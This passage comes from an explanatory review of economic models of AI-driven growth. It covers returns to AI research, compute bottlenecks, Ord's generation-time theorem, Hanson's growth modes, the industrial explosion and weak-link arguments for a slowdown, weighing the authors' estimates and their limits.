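The returns, r, can't stay above 1 forever. They would fall to 0 at the physical limit of what software can do with a given set of chips, because further research would achieve nothing. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. Humans are probably just the first creatures on Earth intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent possible, and they learn with far less computation than today's training methods use.

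Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build such a limit into the feedback model. They run the model many times with different random values for the quantities they are unsure of, and count how often each outcome occurs. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the recent rate into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

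The distance to the limit is the weakest input. It comes from interviews in which people guessed how, and how far, efficiency could rise above that of the human brain. The paper calls these estimates especially speculative. On the forum LessWrong, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

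The distance affects the size of an explosion much more than its duration. In the example with p = 1.1 and a first doubling of one month, a millionfold gain takes 11 months and a trillionfold gain takes 14, so someone could have a fairly accurate estimate of the duration and still be wrong about the total gain by a factor of a million.

These figures assume that r holds steady and then drops to zero at the limit, which would be strange. If r instead starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency, reaching 0 after 40 doublings (a trillionfold gain), it drops below 1 after fewer than seven doublings. The growth rate would then stop rising after about a hundredfold gain, and the remaining ten billionfold gain would come at a falling rate. If r started at 3, the growth rate would keep rising until efficiency had grown about a hundred millionfold. Growth after an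 intelligence explosion therefore depends as much on how r falls as on its starting value, and nobody has measured how r falls.

People might also limit growth deliberately. Eth and Davidson suggest that they might put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the Covid pandemic. Growth could then stay close to exponential, which would otherwise require the unlikely coincidence that r = 1.

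### The objection from computing power

In Jones's equation, labour is the only input to research. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software explosion multiplies the researchers without adding chips. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same machines, most of them may have to wait to run their tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in the equation with a mixture F of labour and the computing power K that goes to research:

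F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The constant γ is the weight of computing in the mixture. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, so more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The condition for an explosion with fixed hardware changes accordingly:

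| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion | Result with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 | Explosion, with p = 1.1 in the long run |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ is larger than β | Slower than exponential, with p = 0.8 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find | Growth with the square of time in the long run |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation.

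The conditions describe what happens as the number of researchers goes to infinity, and a real explosion would stop well before that. With equal weights and equal starting amounts of labour and computing, unlimited labour could multiply effective research effort by at most 2 if σ is 0.5 and by at most 512 if σ is 0.9. Both values rule out an explosion in the long run, but the second allows a large one before the shortage of computing ends it.

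Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between people and computing from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily replace people with computing will do so when wages rise relative to the price of computing, and the size of this response gives σ. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes people and computing strong substitutes.

A second version of the model assumes that new ideas must be tested at close to the size of the newest models, so it counts how many runs of that size a company can afford. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

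The two versions disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment became more expensive because the newest models grew so fast. If we use the price of computing, its share of research spending grew as its price fell, so buyers must be substituting it for labor on a large scale. If we use the price of a large experiment, the share grew as the price rose, which means buyers can't replace these experiments with labor.

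Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. In the second version, the number of large experiments each company could run therefore never changed, so the estimate depends only on changes in headcount and prices. The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, for the years since 2020, and 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the 0.89 as similar to the other results, although it is below 1 and the others are above it.

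### Replies to the objection

Eth and Davidson first reply that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments need. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if experiments of that size remain useful. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms let the same computing do more, but equally so for experiments and for training the newest model, so the number of experiments at the newest model's scale stays the same.

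The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence that they can. But a fixed reduction in experiment size would not remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size runs a thousand times as many, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. If that skill grew in proportion to A, the number of experiments would grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the condition would again be r above 1 for any value of σ.

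AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by finding mistakes before a run begins, stopping it once the result is clear, and comparing it with every earlier result. They could turn to work that needs little computing, such as writing better instructions for existing models or better software around them. Eth and Davidson think these ways round the shortage could sustain an explosion, but accept that relying on them might lower r substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and the computing needed to train and run models as other possible constraints.

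The stock of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops besides the software one, through chip design and chip production. More chips would both ease the shortage of experiments and run more AI researchers, though building factories takes longer than improving software.

Training time could also limit growth. Training a leading model has taken months, and if each generation of AI researchers has to train the next from scratch, new generations can't arrive faster than that. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could finish in three weeks and still give the new model ten times as much effective training. Repeated often enough, this would bring the training time towards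 zero. The growth rate could then keep rising, provided that no other step in building a new system takes a fixed minimum of time.

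## The case for a new and faster exponential

Some steps in building an AI system may take a minimum amount of time, however good the researchers are. Progress would then speed up only until the feedback loop reached its maximum speed, and might continue at a steady rate far above today's. Ord gets this picture from analysing the loop, and the economist Robin Hanson gets a similar one from two million years of economic history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

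### Growth in rounds

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next one. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because each system must exist before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps. Those steps are usually too short to matter, but a round of AI research can take months or years, which is long enough to change the effect of the feedback.

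Let A_n be research efficiency, or some other measure of AI ability, after n rounds. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A_n) is the gain in the next round. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The continuous equation with p = 2 and k = 1 would reach infinity after one year. If each round takes a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. No other choice of f would change that, since only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

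For A to become infinite, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, so the rounds must get shorter without limit. Ord calls the length of the nth round the generation time, T_n, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. According to his theorem, A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total.
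- The boundlessness condition: the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number.

Both conditions are necessary for A to pass every level by a finite date. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above some fixed level. Together the conditions are also sufficient, because if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and A passes every level before then.

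Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the Zeno condition. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number completed by any date is finite. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. Moravec found a similar dividing line for computers that design their successors. A singularity occurs if their speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

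Meeting one condition easily doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. This loop still has no singularity, because its generation times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, yet this loop does have a singularity. A curve's slope is its rise divided by its run. A larger rise in each round makes the steps taller, but the slope can become infinite by some date only if the run shrinks to zero.

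The theorem does not measure how dramatic growth would be. The loop with the singularity would add only about 500 to A in its first century, then pass every finite level in the next seven months, while the loop without one would transform the world, or break down, in its third year. Ord's result makes a singularity much less likely than the continuous models suggest, but growth could still be much faster than exponential.

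It also distinguishes generation time from doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds and f(A) = A², the doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about five weeks in the fifth, although every round still takes a year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but whether that growth can be singular depends only on the generation time.

### A floor under the generation time

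Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already fast. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and a model that kept redesigning its scaffold would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Other loops are much slower. A better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints today's most advanced chips, could take decades. Eth and Davidson propose spending part of each gain in efficiency on shorter training runs. This would speed up one of the slower loops, though Ord expects its generation time to reach a minimum too.

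If each round also improves A by the same percentage, a minimum round length produces the four phases Ord finds plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a super-exponential transition as the rounds get shorter, a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and a levelling-off near a ceiling. Ord adds that the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of the transition, so a hyperbola that fits the early part well would stop fitting before the transition ended.

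Suppose each round doubles research efficiency, the first takes 24 months, each of the next four takes half as long as the one before, and no round can take less than a month.

| Round | Length in months | Finished at month | Research efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 |
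| 17 | 1 | 58.5 | 131,072 |

The acceleration ends after 46.5 months, and from then on efficiency grows 4,096-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the old pace. Without the floor, efficiency would have become infinite at month 48, only six weeks after the floor takes effect. The acceleration brings only a 32-fold gain, and nearly all the growth comes in the steady phase that follows.

The new growth rate depends almost entirely on the minimum time per round. If the minimum is three months, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year; if it is one week, about 4.5 quadrillion-fold. Ord doesn't estimate the minimum, so he predicts the shape of the curve but not its pace. The steady phase could also be short. If efficiency could rise a trillionfold in total before hitting a ceiling, monthly doublings would use up the remaining room in just under three years.

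Ord calls a constant percentage gain per round plausible, but a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee it. Suppose every round takes a month and adds A^p to A, which starts at 1, so the first round always doubles A. With λ = 0.6 to account for duplicated effort, the three values of p below correspond to returns to research of 0.8, 1 and 1.2.

| p | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
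|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 390-fold | 28-fold |
| 1 | 4,096-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 1.1 | 100,000-fold | more than a trillionfold |

The floor removes the infinity, but steady exponential growth still requires p to be exactly 1 unless something else holds the percentage gain constant. Ord gives no separate reason to expect that. A limit on how much a single round can safely change might have this effect. If researchers can't predict how a very different system will behave, they have to build and test it before they go further. Where returns are below 1, a steadily growing supply of chips could also keep the growth rate from falling, as in Jones's model.

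A faster exponential could also arise more simply, if AI systems did exactly what human researchers would have done, but ten times as fast. A curve that doubled every two years would then double every ten weeks, but it would still be exponential. Ord mentions this case to warn that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity or even super-exponential growth. The case assumes that experiments and the supply of chips also speed up tenfold.

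### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson modeled world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, from two million BC to the present. Most of his figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated output from population, assuming that each person consumed roughly the same amount for most of history. Hanson proposed that the whole record was a sequence of "modes", each with its own constant doubling time, and that growth sped up only when one mode replaced another.

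He tried two ways of joining the exponentials together. One simply adds them. The other combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The takeover is abrupt when *a* is large, because the larger term dominates at once, and very gradual when *a* is near 0. With this formula, three exponentials fit the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004.

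| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The comparison in the first row is with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson included it because it had to happen before a human economy could begin, though he admitted that it isn't economic growth.

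In his explanation, parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but usually slow down once the size of the whole limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the economy so much that the rest speeds up to match it. Science may have been such a part. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. A new mode might also be impossible until the economy is large or dense enough to support it, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

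Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had, and would begin after a similar amount of growth. In the table, each new mode shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 140 to 250. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson remarked on how precise this estimate was for such an extraordinary rate.

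The precision comes from the choice of model. The version that adds the exponentials needs four, including an extra mode between farming and industry that doubles every 58 years. Its average error is almost the same, at 1.8 per cent, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 years (about 18 days) to 4 years. Hanson's forecasts also changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post of June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version he favoured weeks, and the abstract of the December 2000 version mentions days, though it says the data suggest this only "weakly".

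The 6.3-year doubling time is partly a forecast. When Hanson made the fit, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. His formula treated the shift to industrial growth as so gradual that the economy was only halfway through it, with faster growth to come. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later blog post, he gives the industrial era a doubling time of 15 years.

A deeper problem is that human history contains only two of these transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which is too few to estimate well how much the speed-ups vary. Even if we assume that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 90 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about six months down to less than a day. Counting the growth of brains as a third case narrows the interval to between five days and a month, but relies on a comparison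 Hanson thought imperfect. The dates are no more reliable, since his preferred model implied that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed.

The estimate for hunting is also weaker than it looks in the table. Hanson had two population figures for the period before 10,000 BC, both from other researchers, and the genetic evidence behind them was consistent with exponential growth but did not show that it happened. He also allowed that the economy might be close to a limit, in which case no faster mode exists. His history is better evidence that a jump to a much faster steady rate is possible than of how fast the next rate would be.

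### Factories that build factories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) links AI progress to economic growth through three successive explosions. In the intelligence explosion, AI systems come to do as much research as people, and then far more. This sets off a technology explosion, in which discoveries in many fields arrive much faster. Better robots then make possible an industrial explosion, in which machines take over the physical work of building more machines.

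MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's model to argue for a technology explosion. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year makes technology improve by 1.25 per cent a year. If effort grew by 40 per cent a year, technology would settle at a growth rate of 12.5 per cent, ten times as fast. To reach that rate immediately, effort would also have to jump more than twentyfold. Together, the jump and a decade of 40 per cent growth would raise research effort about 600-fold and produce a century of progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect effort to rise ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if there is no software explosion.

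They accept that slow experiments, clinical trials and scarce equipment would hold some fields back, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The model's values come from a period in which research effort grew only about twentyfold, so it might not hold for a rise of several hundredfold, let alone ten-millionfold.

The industrial explosion has a different source. Today, a factory owner who buys more machines than the workers can operate gains very little, so the number of workers limits how fast output can grow. If robots could do all the work, including making robots, that limit would disappear. With unchanging technology, twice as many robots and factories would build twice as many new ones in the same time. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that growth would then be exponential, provided resources don't run short.

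Copying alone therefore gives p = 1, even if better researchers don't happen to offset harder problems. Any improvement in technology would push p higher. A software explosion lacks this baseline, because on a fixed stock of chips growth depends on researchers finding new ideas. Davidson and MacAskill argue in their podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

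*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the new doubling time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings. He replaced the human workers in the tables with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested its output. At that rate, it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included.

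A single robot could earn back its cost much sooner than that. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, works day and night, and pays for itself in six weeks. But to double its output, an economy also needs twice the factories, power stations and materials, which take longer to produce than robots. This is why his result hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much.

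Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. Growth would be slower at first because robots and the machines that make them are scarce. He expects the first doubling to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity supply, which would then double again in the next two years.

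These figures measure physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP because the prices needed to do so would collapse as machines made goods cheaper. He also assumes that machines can do every kind of work the industrial sector requires. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer for the first few doublings, but after that it relies on the hope that the remaining tasks will have been automated.

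Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar starting speed by rougher methods, in a research note in which they express limited confidence. They expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system once it is trained, but building the first million robots of a new design would take years. In the meantime, AI systems could direct human workers through phones and sensors, which Davidson and Hadshar guess might raise physical output about tenfold. With current physical technology, the robots that followed would double in number in about a year, or perhaps a few years.

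Robot production currently doubles more slowly, about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Most components are easy to obtain, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that make a robot's joints move accurately, would limit production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Growing much faster than the current trend would also require new factories, and the time to build them is a large part of industry's generation time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a high-tech plant usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest, took ten months.

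An industrial explosion would also supply AI developers with more electricity and chips. If the returns to research are below 1, AI progress could settle at a steady pace set by the factories, after a burst of much faster software improvement.

The robots' doubling time would probably soon shorten, though, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for their cost to halve, and each halving would double the robots' growth rate. If it takes three doublings, p is about 1.33, and a doubling time that started at one year would fall to a week in less than five years.

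Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since fruit flies, which have brains and can move and sense their surroundings, can double their numbers in days. Fruit flies show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't have to build mines, chip factories or power stations. If the shortest possible doubling time were a week, and growth began with 100,000 robots, there would be about 13 billion of them when the acceleration ended. They calculate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots, which weekly doublings would reach in another 13 weeks. If robots could never double faster than every six months, steady growth towards the same number would take about 13 years.

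## The case for a slowdown

Binder's yearly doublings depend on machines that can do every kind of work production needs. If machines can do only most of it, the rest could hold back the whole economy, as many economists expect. Others who doubt that growth would stay fast argue that even very capable AI will take decades to change an economy, that discoveries get harder to make, or that people will choose to hold AI back. Some of these arguments concern limits on AI capability and others only limits on economic output, so someone could accept an intelligence explosion and still expect fairly ordinary growth.

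### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation. They model an economy where all tasks are complements, like designing and building a house. The tasks are "weak links", because total output depends most on whichever is scarcest.

Suppose an economy needs two tasks, and each accounts for half of all costs. A simple formula for its output is

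Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂, the amounts of the two tasks, both start at 1. If machines double the amount of the first task, output rises by a third. If they multiply it by ten, output rises by 82 per cent, and if they multiply it by a thousand, by 99.8 per cent. If the first task becomes free and unlimited, output doubles, and nothing more that happens in that half of the economy can raise it further.

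The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure that Whitfill and Wu estimated for researchers and computing. In this formula it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
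|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in most of their work. At that value, unlimited free cognitive labour would make the economy less than a fifth richer. The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches 1, so its size depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

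The rule also assumes that people whose tasks are automated do no other work. If people did both tasks in the example, and those freed from the first were equally good at the second, X₂ would double and output would eventually quadruple instead of doubling. Binder's answer about the last few human tasks relies on the same movement of workers. Either way, the gain happens once. A doubling spread over 15 years means growth of 4.7 per cent a year, which then stops unless machines take over more tasks.

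Weak links also explain why a technology can improve enormously yet have little effect on growth. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become so cheap. People spend a growing share of their money on things that are still expensive to produce, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers. People now carry 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s, yet information technology still accounts for less than 5 per cent of American GDP.

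In one version of the model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but the economy grows at a constant exponential rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Research can have weak links too, so the argument applies to AI capability as well as output. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. As long as AI research needs even one such human step, faster machines can speed it up by only a limited amount. But if an intelligence explosion means that AI systems do all of AI research, then by definition no human step remains. Weak links in research can therefore delay the explosion in capability, but the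 ones that matter afterwards are in the rest of the economy.

### How slow a growth explosion could be

Jones and Tonetti studied how much of past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between then and 2023.

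To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. For American business as a whole, they put the machines' advantage at 3.6 points a year or more. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1.

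They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. One set of simulations continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. What happens later depends on the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes.
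- If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work.
- If the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth creeps up towards 19 per cent a year.

For the next 75 years, the three paths are almost impossible to tell apart.

In the other set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his May 2026 talk, Jones presented a newer run of the same scenario, in which growth reaches 13 per cent.

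The computer-industry case corresponds roughly to p = 2.06 in the growth equation. With 4.2 per cent growth at the start, the equation alone would reach infinity in about 22 years. The full simulation, which begins in 2020, takes nearly 40 years, so the weak links delay the explosion by less than two decades. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. His model supports a permanent slowdown only if there is at least one essential task that machines can never do.

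### If machines can do everything

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. As in the industrial explosion, the number of workers would no longer limit output.

In the paper's first model, output is A × K^b, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. Growth is faster than exponential if r, the returns to research, and b add up to more than 1. The paper uses an r of 0.32 for the American economy, which is far too low for research to sustain an explosion by itself. But if doubling all the machines doubles output, b is 1 and the sum is 1.32. The sum would still be above 1 if doubling the machines raised output by a little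 over 60 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti use almost the same value for r, and growth in their model also explodes when automation is complete. The two papers differ much less on the effects of full automation than on whether and when it will happen.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second model assumes no new technology. They guess that the human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, which puts the cost of hardware for an AI worker at about $15,000. An economy that invested 20 per cent of its output could then grow by 30 per cent a year. If their guess is too low and an AI worker costs ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The model leaves out falling hardware prices, which would make that rate easier to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even.

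Fast growth might not even require complete automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the group's own simulation, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI does only 30 per cent of tasks, though growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to do 50 to 70 per cent. These effects are much larger than the small gains at σ = 0.3 in the table, even though both approaches model the economy as a set of tasks.

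Much of the disagreement is about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century in which each machine took over a narrow range of tasks, and the hardest tasks took longest to automate. They suggest that people may still do some work for several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at every such task that growth requires, because nobody has to invent a separate machine for each job if one system can learn them all. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, and thinks the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

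The dispute over weak links should probably focus on whether any essential task will always need people. Such a task would eventually hold back any economy, but few tasks are both essential and permanently human. Professional sport may always need human players, but a factory that builds robots doesn't need professional sport. Weak links are therefore good evidence that output would lag behind AI capability, but much weaker evidence that it would stay behind.

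### Capability without output

Economic growth could still lag AI capability by a long time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capability is already happening and expect it to continue, but they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They don't call this a forecast and make no claim about 2080 or 2100, but they have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year up to 2033.

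The first argument for a slowdown is that people misjudge growth rates, so it is better to ask how much richer a country will be by a certain date. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. At 16.6 per cent, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Because growth would start from about 2 per cent and rise gradually, it would have to exceed 16.6 per cent in later years to reach those sizes on time.

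Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion. They argue that it does so only if five assumptions hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
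- AI also automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second assumption is Baumol's point again. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of the economy's parts, each weighted by its share of spending. If automated goods make up 20 per cent of spending and their output grows by 50 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent, the whole economy grows by 11.6 per cent. If automated goods become so cheap that they make up only 5 per cent of spending, the economy grows by 4.4 per cent, even though their output still grows by 50 per cent a year.

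It is hard to predict what people would buy instead. Imas suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the scarce things might be "relational" goods and services, which people value partly because a human helped make or provide them. Scarce physical inputs, and messy jobs that machines can only partly do, would have a similar effect.

The third assumption matters because machines that can produce more don't create growth if nobody buys what they make or pays to install them. The fourth fits the weak-link model well. When every link is essential, damage to one can seriously harm the whole, so Jones thinks AI could do harm much faster than it brings benefits.

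An explosion looks less likely if it requires five conditions rather than one, but these conditions are not independent. AI that automated research could also speed up automation everywhere else and find better defences against cyberattacks. The conditions may not all be necessary either, since Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 per cent growth without any improvement in technology. The argument is strongest on timing, because firms, customers and builders have to change what they do before better AI shows up in GDP, and 15 years isn't long for that. The claim covers only those years, so it doesn't conflict with Jones's slow explosion, and it sets no limit on AI capability.

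In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed signs that would show an economic singularity was approaching. If computers could replace everything else, people would spend a larger share of their money on them as they got cheaper, more of the national income would go to the owners of capital, and productivity growth would speed up. He found that most of these signs were missing and concluded that the singularity was not near.

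More recent figures are mixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. A rise is what we would expect if a singularity were approaching, but the small share of computers in the economy is evidence against one. The capital share is also a doubtful warning sign, because in one of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulations it stays at around 37 per cent while growth explodes. In that simulation, new tasks for machines keep making up for the falling price of what they already do.

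Forecasters mostly side with the cautious economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, led by the economist Ezra Karger, surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public about how AI would affect the American economy. The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI is better than people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), while the experts as a whole expected around 4 per cent.

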